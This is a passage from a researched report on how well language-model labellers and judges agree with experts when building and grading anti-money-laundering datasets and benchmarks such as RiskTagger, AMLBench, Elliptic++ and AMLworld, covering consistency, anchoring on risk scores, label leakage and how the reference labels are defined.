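Converting the ratings to a single label also changes what agreement with the experts means. In the 113-account sample, RiskTagger rated 63 accounts above None, and the experts rated 62 of those at least Low, so the final label of 1 was right 98 percent of the time by the experts' standard. But a program that labelled all 63 accounts 1 without reading anything would have done equally well. Much of the accuracy comes from the trace, which started from the thieves' addresses.

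### How often models repeat a label

Lin and colleagues don't report a repeat run. They set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to 0.3 "to ensure deterministic and reproducible outputs". A low temperature reduces variation but doesn't remove it, and even a temperature of zero may not. In *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025), some models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave fully consistent outputs at temperature zero on financial tasks, while a 120-billion-parameter model was consistent only 12.5 percent of the time. A validator therefore has to test the consistency of the specific model that will produce the labels.

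*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured how consistently AI agents decided whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate 50 invented transaction alerts. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same decision in every run on 68 percent of the alerts, Claude Sonnet 4 on 82 percent and Qwen 2.5 7B on all of them. Some of this agreement may be artificial, because when the software couldn't find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in "investigate" and kept no record of doing so.

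The number of runs also affects the result. If a model gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, three runs will all match 73 percent of the time, but eight runs only 43 percent. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same number of runs for each model.

Newer models don't seem to make much more consistent decisions than older ones. In *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 cases three times, half of them transaction alerts and half errors in financial data. On average, 94 to 95 percent of a case's runs gave the most common decision for that case. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 had both scored about 94 percent on the same measure, which is more lenient than counting only the cases where every run matched. But only 45 to 52 percent of the newer models' runs made the most common sequence of lookups with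 the same inputs. In one case, all three Sonnet runs reached the same decision, even though one worded a search differently and found no history while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases.

A model can also repeat the same mistake. In another *DFAH-Bench* experiment, two models had to decide whether to permit actions in 108 invented banking situations, where written rules determined the right answer. One model repeated its most common verdict 98.7 percent of the time but was right only 54.5 percent of the time. The other repeated its most common verdict 93.1 percent of the time and was right 82.6 percent of the time. Repeat runs can show that labels are unreliable, but consistent labels still need to be checked against something else.

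### Which part of a system causes a flag

The main system in the audit monitors bitcoin transactions from Elliptic++, where the labels cover both transactions and wallets. It works in stages:

1. One detector scores each transaction's risk from 0 to 1, and another scores the wallets linked to it.
2. An AI agent gathers evidence, and a second agent retrieves clauses from six regulatory documents.
3. A language model reads the evidence, the clauses and the transaction's score, then gives a verdict with citations. (The audit calls this model a judge, but its job here is to label transactions.)
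4. A gate, which is another language-model check, cancels a flag if the cited clauses don't support it.
5. A fixed rule flags the transaction anyway if any linked wallet scores at least 0.90.

Chaughule and colleagues divided the credit for flags among the model, the gate and the rule using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a result among the players who produced it. They switched the three parts on and off in every combination and recorded how often the system flagged each transaction. A part's credit is the average change in how often the system flags a transaction when that part is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts.

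Suppose the model would flag a transaction, the gate would cancel that flag, and the rule would flag the transaction regardless. There are six possible orders:

| Order of switching on | Model's effect | Gate's effect | Rule's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, gate, rule | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Model, rule, gate | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate, model, rule | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Gate, rule, model | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Rule, model, gate | 0 | 0 | +1 |
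| Rule, gate, model | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| **Average** | **+0.33** | **−0.17** | **+0.83** |

The credits add up to 1, for the one flag the full system produces. The model gets some credit because it would have caused a flag in a system without the gate, although removing the model from the full system would change nothing.

The audit did this for 120 transactions. Eighty were licit, and the other 40 were hard cases linked to illicit wallets, though only eight of those 40 were illicit themselves. The system flagged a transaction 58.7 percent of the time on average. The rule contributed 55.4 percentage points, about 94 percent of the total. The model contributed 11.9 points, and the gate lowered the rate by 8.7.

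All of the model's credit came from false alarms on licit transactions. When Llama 3.1 8B was the model, it flagged 86 percent of the licit transactions with high risk scores, none of those with low scores, and none of the eight illicit ones. The rule wasn't accurate either. It fired on only four of the eight illicit transactions, and the system flagged nearly half of the licit ones. The rule's 94 percent share means that it caused most of the flags, but doesn't measure whether they were right.

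### Models that follow a risk score

The pattern in Llama's verdicts suggests it was following the risk score. To test this, Chaughule and colleagues gave models the same evidence twice and changed only the score, from 0.10 to 0.90. If a model's verdict is based on the evidence, it should stay roughly the same. They used 76 sets of evidence, including 24 Elliptic++ transactions, whose features are anonymous numbers, and 28 written cases that stated the relevant facts plainly.

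The table gives the share of verdicts that were flags when the score was 0.90 minus the share when it was 0.10, in percentage points. A value of 100 means the score alone decided the verdict. The system's own prompt included an instruction to match the verdict to a risk level based on the score, so the audit also used a neutral prompt that described the score as an uncertain estimate.

| Model | Written cases, system's prompt | Written cases, neutral prompt | Anonymous data, system's prompt | Anonymous data, neutral prompt |
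|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

With that prompt, Qwen2.5 14B never flagged anything, so its zero isn't a success. On the written cases, the largest model mostly relied on the facts, and the neutral prompt helped every model. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

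Following the detector's score is reasonable on anonymous data, because the detector was fairly good and nobody could judge a transaction from unexplained numbers. But the resulting labels mostly restate that score, so a developer who used them to grade the same detector would largely be comparing it with itself.

Results from another field suggest that telling a model to follow the evidence may not be enough. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 recheck business messages that people had already labelled for compliance. An older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these when it saw only the message, but 11.3 percent when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. When the researchers attached wrong labels to messages that the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1 switched about 10 percent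 of its previously correct answers to the wrong label. A warning to ignore the earlier label prevented the loss of accuracy on these messages, but a similar warning didn't help in a separate scoring test. The most direct solution is to leave earlier labels and scores out of the prompt.

Hiding the scores from the final model didn't fully work in Chaughule and colleagues' system, because the agent that gathered the evidence had already seen them. A simple classifier could still often tell high-score from low-score cases by features such as the number of wallet lookups and tool errors. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high-score case above a random low-score one, was 0.80, compared with 0.49 when the researchers shuffled the labels. A validator can run the same test on any evidence that is supposed to be independent of a score. If the evidence still predicts the score, an agent that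 never sees the score has to gather the evidence again.

A validator can also change facts that should affect the label. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) propose changes such as removing a payment link to a high-risk counterparty, then check whether the decision changes as expected and whether the explanation stops citing the missing link. They tested this only on synthetic data, but the method would suit RiskTagger well. A validator could remove the transfers that supposedly make an account High and see whether the rating falls. Each version needs several runs, since a single changed rating could be random.

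### Missing verdicts and irrelevant citations

A software setting made the language model seem to contribute almost nothing in the audit's first runs. Nobody had set the maximum prompt length, so the server cut off long prompts without warning. The model returned no verdict on 70 percent of the 120 transactions when the limit was about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but returned one on every transaction when the limit was 32,000. In a separate test with a limit of 2,048 tokens, two models produced no valid verdict in any of 720 calls.

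The full system still produced flags during the first runs because the fixed rule didn't need the model. A validator who looked only at final labels could easily have missed the failure. Counting missing and unreadable answers before calculating agreement would have revealed it.

Citations weren't a reliable sign of sound reasoning either. Chaughule and colleagues kept the facts of the written cases but replaced the relevant legal clauses with ones about other kinds of laundering. With the score hidden, Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 90 percent of the cases that broke the rules. Those flags may be correct, since the facts still described laundering and a model may detect it without the right clause. But the models often quoted an irrelevant clause as the reason for the flag. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 103 of 138 such flags. Every quotation passed the system's citation check, because it only confirmed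 that the words appeared in the retrieved text.

### Results on new transactions

Chaughule and colleagues then tested the system on later transactions whose linked wallets had no close connection to the wallet detector's training period. They chose 74 that the transaction detector had scored below 0.5, so these were difficult cases. The system flagged 12 of the 26 illicit transactions (46 percent) and 18 of the 48 licit ones (38 percent).

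Illicit transactions were 1.23 times as likely to be flagged, with a 95 percent interval from 0.71 to 2.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Every flag came from the fixed rule, and the language model flagged none of the 74 on its own. In a separate group of 80 licit transactions from the same period, the system flagged 46 percent, the same rate as for the illicit ones.

The data did contain some useful information. On a larger set of similar cases, a simple statistical model that combined ten features of the transaction network flagged illicit transactions 3.19 times as often as licit ones. The ratio for the wallet rule on that set was 1.80. Chaughule and colleagues trained the simple model on only 56 illicit examples and call it a proof of concept, but it is a useful baseline because a language-model labeller that can't beat it adds cost without improving accuracy.

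### Looking for leaked labels

A label leaks when the system's input contains the right answer or something calculated from it. In 17 of the audit's 154 investigations, a tool gave the evidence-gathering agent fields based on the dataset's labels, including a wallet's own label. Elliptic++ marks a wallet illicit if it took part in any illicit transaction, so a wallet's label could reveal the answer. Chaughule and colleagues re-ran those investigations without the fields, and only one result changed. That change came from the wallet rule, which doesn't use the leaked fields, so the leak probably had little effect.

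Some leaks are easy to find with a text search. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) describes a program that lists a test's correct answers and recognisable paraphrases of them, then searches for these in everything the model can read before the test starts. Its developers wrote it after finding that their software had copied each task's success criteria into the prompt. For RiskTagger, the list would include tag names such as "Bybit Exploit", since the experts automatically rated accounts with that tag High.

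A text search can't find label information contained in a numeric feature. Li and Laux created 16 new features for Elliptic++ addresses and removed seven before training because they were based on the labels. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (2026) found that most of the original features that seem to describe a single transaction draw on later events, a problem mentioned earlier. To find leaks like these, a validator has to check how each feature was calculated and whether the information it uses would have been available when the system made its decision.

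## How well do language models agree with people when grading AI outputs?

RiskTagger labels accounts, but most of the evidence on how closely language models match experts comes from judges, which are models that grade the output of other AI systems. In both jobs, a model reads material, applies written criteria and gives a verdict, and researchers compare a sample of its verdicts with people's. The results for judges therefore help to show whether 84 percent is high, low or ordinary.

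### How a judge works

A judge needs a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good output. If the output is an AI investigator's account of where stolen money went, the criteria might be that it names the right bridge and cites a transaction for each step. The developer puts the rubric and the output into a prompt and usually asks the judge for reasons as well as a verdict.

Many judges grade one output at a time, with a score or a yes-or-no answer. A pairwise judge picks the better of two outputs. That is often easier than choosing a score, but the better output can still be wrong. Some judges also receive a reference answer, so they only have to compare the output with it.

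In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had each judge compare a system's answer with a reference answer and score it 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for a full match. The judge then scored it again with the two answers in the opposite order. The final score was the average of the two scores, divided by 4 to give a value from 0 to 1.

Less often, developers have a panel of judges vote, or have several models debate before one gives a verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, of which 132 relied on prompting, 18 combined several judgments and 10 trained the judge on graded examples. The most common judge was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so much of the published evidence concerns models well behind the current ones.

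### Where "above 80 percent" came from

Language model judges became popular after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. Human experts and GPT-4 compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. Agreement above 80 percent has since been a common standard for judges.

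Those figures leave out ties. Zheng and colleagues also calculated agreement with ties included, counting GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers were swapped. GPT-4 then agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 63 percent of the time. Random choices would match half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. After correcting for chance, GPT-4's score is 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. GPT-4 did about as well as a second expert either way, but the "above 80 percent" figure depends on leaving out the hard cases.

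MT-Bench also measured which answer people preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer. Han and colleagues describe *JudgeBench*, a 2024 benchmark that tested judges on pairs of answers in which the better answer was the correct one. Many strong judges did only slightly better than chance. Current models would probably do much better on the same questions, but a judge that usually agrees with people's preferences may not be able to recognise a correct answer.

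In an early test in finance, *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (Aguda, Siddagangappa and colleagues, 2024) compared how well GPT-4, PaLM 2 and MPT Instruct labelled relationships in financial documents, such as the link between a person and a company. It concluded only that the best models could replace crowdworkers without financial expertise, and it proposed a reliability index for choosing which labels an expert should check. All three models are now obsolete. The task was easier than labelling launderers because the document usually includes the relationship, whereas a transaction record doesn't show why somebody moved the money.

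### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the healthcare review, 13 studies reported how often a judge agreed with experts, with figures ranging from 66 to 96 percent and a median of 83 percent. Ten studies reported kappa, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78. RiskTagger's 84.1 percent and 0.77 are close to both medians. The medians may overstate how well judges agree with experts in general, because researchers whose judges did badly have less reason to publish the figure.

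Several recent studies also measured human-human agreement:

- Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether chatbots broke rules against behaviour such as flattery. Two people checked each reply in a sample. A second sample covered all nine rules equally.
- Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, used Llama 3.3 70B to classify how chatbots respond when a user disputes an answer. One expert labelled 320 responses, and another labelled 100 of the same ones.
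- Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, used GPT-4o to grade chatbots' conversations with simulated patients, many of them at risk of suicide or other harm. Six clinicians graded 151 conversations, with at least three ratings for each.
- Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, had three models answer seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 replies to users with symptoms of psychosis.
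- Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, had a judge check whether simulated patients expressed their medical histories correctly.

Han and colleagues compared 54 models with three human annotators on 1,994 answers. The table gives percent agreement and kappa where the studies report them.

| Study | Model with people | People with each other |
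|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, first sample | 86.7 percent, 0.71 | 88.9 percent, 0.76 |
| Huang and colleagues, balanced sample | 82.2 percent, 0.65 | 86.7 percent, 0.73 |
| Alnasser and colleagues | 82.2 percent, 0.67 | 77.5 percent, 0.58 |
| Vowels and colleagues | 94.2 percent | 89.4 percent |
| Reese and colleagues, best judge | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Shawon and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Han and colleagues, best judge | 0.81 | 0.80 |
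| RiskTagger | 84.1 percent, 0.77 | not reported |

By these standards, RiskTagger's agreement is respectable but unremarkable, and including the control accounts makes it look slightly better. Without them, its kappa is 0.65, which is towards the lower end of the healthcare range and close to the 0.67 that Li and colleagues report for MedVAL, a system that also sorted cases into four risk levels.

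People in these studies agreed with each other on 77.5 to 89.4 percent of items. RiskTagger's 84.1 percent falls within that range, so RiskTagger could be better or worse than a second expert. Many of the samples are also too small to measure slight differences reliably. For example, Huang and colleagues' first figure for agreement between people comes from 90 replies, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 81 to 94 percent.

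### Why a judge can seem better than the experts

Vowels and colleagues conclude that their judge was more consistent with the clinicians' standard than the clinicians were with one another. But they compared the judge with a consensus of at least three ratings, and compared the clinicians with each other in pairs. A consensus cancels out some individual mistakes, so it is easier to match than a single clinician's ratings.

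A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and each clinician independently gives the right one with probability *p*. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.894

This gives *p* = 0.944. A majority of three such clinicians would be right about 99 percent of the time, and a fourth would match that majority on about 94 percent of questions. The judge matched the majority on 94.2 percent, so it may be no better than a fourth clinician. If the disagreements were instead concentrated on a few questions where everyone was guessing, a fourth clinician would match the majority on only about 89 percent, and the judge's lead would be real. Scoring each clinician against a consensus of the others would show which is the case.

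The rule for combining experts' judgments can have an even larger effect on measured agreement. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83 percent of items but with the majority of experts on only 51 percent. The RiskTagger paper doesn't explain how its two experts settled their disagreements, so a reader can't tell how strict its comparison was.

Agreement also depends on whether the experts see the model's answer first. *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier Portuguese datasets in which language models labelled how relevant documents were to a search. In one, researchers graded a sample by hand and got a kappa of only 0.31. In the other, an expert reviewed the model's labels and disagreed with none of them. The datasets differ in other ways, but the developers of the second warned that reviewers tend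 to accept a label they have seen unless it is badly wrong. The same tendency could have raised RiskTagger's agreement with its experts if they saw its ratings first.

### Weak spots behind a good average

A judge can agree well with people on average but poorly on a particular criterion. Reese and colleagues combined their three judges into a panel that decided by majority vote. The panel's overall kappa was 0.74, but its kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. Agreement was highest on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, which is easy to see in the text. It was lowest on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion, which takes interpretation. Each criterion had only 64 replies, so these values are uncertain, but the gap between the highest and lowest is large.

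Huang and colleagues found a similar gap for flattery. Two people agreed on 90 percent of the replies, but Claude Opus 4.6 matched people only 70 percent of the time, and judges from OpenAI and Google 65 percent. People evidently shared an idea of excessive praise that the models didn't get from the rubric.

Language models also have trouble with questions of degree. Alnasser and colleagues' judge had to decide whether a chatbot had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. The two experts agreed on 69 of the 100 responses they both graded, but the judge matched them on only 45 percent of those 69, even though cases that experts agree on are usually easier. When the researchers reduced the choice to keeping or dropping the claim, the judge matched the experts' consensus 85 percent of the time. It seems to have put the line between "kept" and "softened" in a different place than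 the experts did. RiskTagger may have a similar problem with High and Medium, which its prompt doesn't define.

Very high agreement can also be uninformative. GPT-4o matched the clinicians on all 1,270 *K-Bench* items about clinical judgement. But the chatbots in the finished benchmark averaged 99.8 out of 100 on that section, so a judge that always gave full marks would probably have done nearly as well. On the severity of suicide risk, where answers varied more, GPT-4o matched the consensus 77.5 percent of the time.

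### Planted errors

A sample in which nearly every output is correct can't show much about whether a judge detects mistakes. Shawon and colleagues' simulated patients expressed 96.6 percent of 8,210 medical concepts accurately, so the researchers added errors by replacing concepts with related ones from a structured medical vocabulary. According to Li and colleagues' review, the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on the altered ones.

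The judge's errors may not explain all of that fall. One person could accept a substitute close in meaning to the original while another marks it wrong, and kappa would then be low even for a good judge. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on agreement over ordinary samples, including in transaction data, where launderers are rare.

### Do panels help?

A panel of judges is more accurate than its members only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If they all fail on the same items, the majority is still right only 80 percent of the time.

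Panels also gain little when one judge is much better than the others. If three independent judges are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 90.2 percent of the time. Reese and colleagues' panel had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, slightly below the 0.75 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had on its own. Qwen had 0.68 and Kimi 0.56.

Li and colleagues found that panels of models often had some of the highest agreement among the healthcare studies, including 96 percent in one study. But the studies covered different tasks, which may explain the difference. A bank considering three models for labelling accounts should first test each one separately, since the best one alone may do just as well.

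### Which biases carry over to transaction labels?

Judges may favour outputs from their own model family. Li and colleagues explain that related models share training data and gaps in knowledge, so a GPT judge may approve an error that GPT models often make. This bias is hard to measure because the favoured outputs may be better. In the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave their own answers win rates about 10 and 25 percent higher than people did, but the study had too little data to confirm a bias.

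Huang and colleagues checked for favouritism by Claude by having GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro regrade the replies that Claude had graded. The order of the 26 chatbots hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. This is good evidence against strong favouritism, but it doesn't rule out errors that all three judges share, and all three differed from people on flattery. Shared errors are also a concern for transaction data, where a detector built on the same model as the labeller could be given credit for repeating the labeller's mistakes.

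Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, matters less. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65 percent of pairs. Developers can run both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. A model labelling one account does not compare two answers, but it still reads the transactions in some order. Shuffling them and labelling the account again would show whether their order affects the label.

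Length can also mislead a judge. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by rewording items already in a list, adding no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. The healthcare review still lists length and fluency among the features that judges favour. This would matter for a judge grading AI investigators' written reports, since a long, confident report may contain a wrong trace. When a model labels accounts, the closest equivalent is the length of the transaction record. A busy account gives the model more chances to find something that looks suspicious, so an evaluator should compare error rates for busy and quiet accounts.

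Recent work by Fernandes and colleagues measures leniency better. They asked four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts to grade how well legal documents answered a search, from 0 to 2. Three language models, each with two prompts, graded the same 812 pairs of searches and documents. The models consistently overrated relevance, with an average error of 0.46 to 0.66 points, and their kappas with the auditors ranged from 0.32 to 0.53. Rankings of search systems based on the models' grades were less reliable for precision and recall, which matter most for laundering detectors, than for measures that reward putting relevant documents near the top.

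The direction of such a bias is hard to predict for transactions. RiskTagger tended to rate accounts lower than its experts did, although a model that labels items relevant too readily might also label transactions suspicious too readily. Prompts can also change the direction. Li and colleagues describe a judge in medical education that graded leniently until researchers prompted it to be stricter. An evaluator therefore has to measure the bias again after changing the model or the prompt.

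The most serious problem for transaction labels is that language models grade poorly on questions they can't answer themselves. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 1,200 answers that people had marked for correctness, including answers to difficult business and finance questions. A model could have high overall agreement with people and still struggle to grade answers to questions it had itself answered wrongly. Giving it a correct answer written by a person helped a lot. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed with people more closely when given good reference answers than GPT-4o did when given reference answers written by a model.

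Some of the best results for judges are therefore a poor guide to transaction labelling. Han and colleagues' judges had a reference answer for every question, and half of the 54 models met the researchers' standard for matching people. A labeller has no reference answer, because its job is to produce one. It may also lack a fact that it can't work out by reasoning, as RiskTagger did when it rated Bybit's own account High. A stronger model with the same input could easily have made the same mistake.

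## Where do benchmarks for money-laundering AI get their answers?

Researchers who build benchmarks for money-laundering AI get their reference labels in several ways. Some trace the money from real thefts, some simulate a banking system in which they know who the criminals are, and some have a language model pick out likely cases for an expert to check. Every method depends on a definition of laundering, so a system can lose points just for using a different definition.

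### AMLBench

Fu and colleagues built AMLBench from 24 real incidents between 2018 and 2025, with 5.05 million Ethereum transfers. For each incident, an AI agent gets search tools and an average of 14 known transfers. It looks up accounts, chooses which branches to follow, and submits a list of the transfers it considers part of the case. The score measures how closely this list matches the benchmark's labels.

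The main test used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with one run per case and at most 50 rounds of searching. The table shows six of the cases and the average for all 24.

| Case | Labelled transfers | Transfers submitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upbit | 431,719 | 1,800 | 85.2 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94.2 percent | 1.0 percent |
| PlusToken | 48,074 | 903 | 100 percent | 1.9 percent |
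| Lendf.Me | 529 | 338 | 99.4 percent | 63.5 percent |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 16.7 percent | 0.5 percent |
| ATO | 51 | 333 | 15.3 percent | 100 percent |
| Average of 24 cases | | | 80.8 percent | 59.7 percent |

The averages are macro averages, which give every case the same weight. Upbit, PlusToken and Bybit contain 98 percent of the labelled transfers, so pooling the cases would cut recall from 59.7 to about 1.7 percent. Leaving those three out would raise recall to 68 percent.

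The low recall in the largest cases is weak evidence of poor judgement. The agent submitted 2,085 transfers for Bybit, which could not have covered much more than 1 percent of the labels even if all of them had been correct. The agent needed more time or a better way to submit whole branches at once. ATO is more worrying, because the agent submitted 333 of the case's 334 transfers and so hardly distinguished between them.

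### Who labelled the 24 cases?

The labels for 23 cases come from a 2024 study by Wu and others. *Towards Understanding Crypto Money Laundering in Web3* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which seems to be an earlier version of that study, describes how they built the dataset, EthereumHeist. They started from addresses that Etherscan had tagged "Heist" and assumed that accounts receiving the stolen money were launderers, unless they belonged to a service such as an exchange. A program applied this rule to each layer of recipients in turn, ignoring accounts that had received very little stolen money and treating accounts with too many transactions as unlisted services.

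Anyone can reproduce such a rule, but like the Elliptic++ rule for wallets, it can flag innocent people whom criminals paid. Because it treats mixers as exits, it can't label money after it leaves one. *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* (2026) criticises earlier tracing methods for stopping at mixers, and warns that these methods can add noise and miss real laundering when one transaction involves several swaps.

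The EthereumHeist rule could be checked on only one theft, Upbit, because Etherscan had tagged the thief's laundering accounts there. More than 90 percent of the accounts the rule found were correct according to those tags, even eight layers from the theft. This measures precision, but the paper doesn't report how many of the tagged accounts the rule missed.

The Bybit labels have a different source. In *FlowShield*, Fu, Deppeler and colleagues (2026) took laundering tags from blockchain security companies and "normal" tags from Arkham, a blockchain analytics company. They audited 800 transactions on Ethereum and Bitcoin and found no wrong labels. Only 200 of the 800 were Ethereum transactions labelled as laundering, so the 95 percent interval for the error rate in that group extends to about 1.9 percent, which would be about 3,800 of the Bybit labels in AMLBench. They don't describe the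 evidence they used for the audit, which matters because checking that a label matches a company's tag is much easier than checking that the tag is right.

The two sources give very different answers for the same theft. In *FlowShield*, Fu and colleagues ran the EthereumHeist rule on the Bybit data and compared the results with the companies' tags. The rule's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 16.7 out of 100. If the tags are right, the rule behind 23 of AMLBench's answer keys performs poorly on Bybit, the remaining case. The rule may work better on older, simpler thefts, but a system's scores on Bybit and on the other cases don't measure quite the same thing.

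Labels made by a rule also make trained detectors' scores hard to interpret. FlowShield's own detector was trained on 60 percent of each dataset and scored 98.1 on Upbit and 99.2 on AscendEX, both labelled by the EthereumHeist rule. The scores would be high whether the detector had learned to recognise laundering or to imitate the rule.

The labels also depend on how far researchers trace the stolen funds. For the Upbit theft, the data used for FlowShield has 17,488 labelled transfers, while AMLBench has 431,719. Scored against the smaller set, GPT-6 Astra's recall could be as high as 8.8 percent instead of 0.4 percent.

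These datasets' authors also overlap. Qishuang Fu is an author of AMLBench and of both studies that supplied its labels, and Dan Lin led both EthereumHeist and RiskTagger. Agreement among these projects about what counts as laundering is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams.

### Does a transfer of nothing count as laundering?

In the Lendf.Me case, a 2020 theft from a lending service, GPT-6 Astra saw all 529 labelled transfers but submitted only 336 of them. Of the 193 it left out, 192 had zero value. Removing those 192 from the answer key would raise the recall of the same submission from 63.5 to 99.7 percent.

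These labels may be a by-product of the tracing rule, which collects each suspected account's transactions regardless of amount. Zero-value transfers are arguably worth including, since they can show that two accounts had contact, which an investigator might want to know. But the agent's instructions specified "relevant" transfers and didn't mention zero values, so leaving them out was reasonable.

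The definition can even affect which model looks best. Fu and colleagues ran four OpenAI models three times each on another case, Cashio, which has 30 labelled transfers. GPT-6 Astra had an average recall of 80 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra had 50 percent. All 12 runs found all 14 labelled transfers that moved money after the first known stolen transfer, so the whole gap came from transfers that had zero value or happened earlier. An earlier transfer might help show who funded the attack, but it isn't part of the trail of stolen money.

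RiskTagger and its experts disagreed about the same kind of transfer on five accounts. If RiskTagger's rating of None is right for all five, agreement rises from 84.1 to 88.5 percent.

Some omissions are harder to explain this way. In the BadgerDAO case, the agent saw all 189 labelled transfers and submitted only one. Somebody would have to read those transfers to find out whether the agent or the labels were wrong. Zero-value transfers are simpler to handle, because benchmark designers can tell the agent whether they count and report recall with and without them.

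### Simulated laundering

The developers of a simulator know where all the money came from, so they don't need to trace it. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes AMLworld, a simulator from IBM. It creates people, companies and banks that pay salaries, buy supplies and move savings. A few of the people and companies are criminals with income from one of nine sources, such as smuggling or extortion.

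AMLworld tags illegal income and follows it through every later payment, even when it mixes with legal money. If A pays B $100 from smuggling, B pays $50 of it to C, and C pays $25 of that to D, all three payments count as laundering. The largest datasets have up to 180 million transactions, and between 1 in 807 and 1 in 1,750 are laundering, depending on the version.

AMLworld labels every transaction that meets its own definition of laundering. Such complete labels are almost impossible to get for real bank data, and they let an evaluator calculate exact precision and recall under that definition. If a criminal boss pays employees with illicit money, AMLworld counts the wages as laundering. A bank analyst who saw an ordinary salary payment would have no reason to report it, and the benchmark would count that as a miss.

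The simulator also plants eight patterns for detectors to find, including the fan-out, where one account pays several others, and the cycle, where money returns to the account it left. Altman and colleagues compared the frequency of two of these patterns with the results of a study of a large Italian bank. About one transaction in 21,440 fit the two patterns in their data, compared with about one in 21,000 at the bank. This is encouraging, but the Italian study looked for only those two patterns and may have missed examples of them. The comparison can't show whether real launderers use the other six patterns as often as they appear in the simulated data, or use methods that the simulator leaves out.

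AMLworld is difficult, even with planted patterns. The best detector in the original tests had an F1 of 63 on a small dataset with more crime and 27 on a similar one with less. When three kinds of detector trained on high-crime data were tested on the small low-crime dataset without retraining, two scored zero and the third scored 0.02. If changing the simulator's settings can lower scores this much, a good score on AMLworld is limited evidence of how a detector would perform at a real bank.

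Knowing the patterns can directly help a language model. Pirmorad (2025), in *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection*, tested GPT-4o on 2,000 AMLworld transactions, half of them laundering. The prompt included an example of each of the eight patterns, taken from the same dataset, and four innocent examples. GPT-4o was right 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If 1 in 807 transactions were laundering, the same error rates would make only about one flag in 480 correct.

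One of the published explanations also shows that a model can name a pattern that isn't there. GPT-4o called a transaction a fan-out because one account had repeatedly paid another, but a fan-out needs at least two recipients. GPT-4o is an old model, and current models would probably do better. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) provides a smaller version of the data, which makes testing current models cheaper.

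The risk is greater when one team designs both the simulator and the detector. *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that generated about 1.09 million transactions and reports an F1 of 0.90 for the team's detector on their own test data. The team also tried the detector on SynthAML, an outside dataset, which is a better test, although that data is also synthetic.

### A model screens and an expert checks

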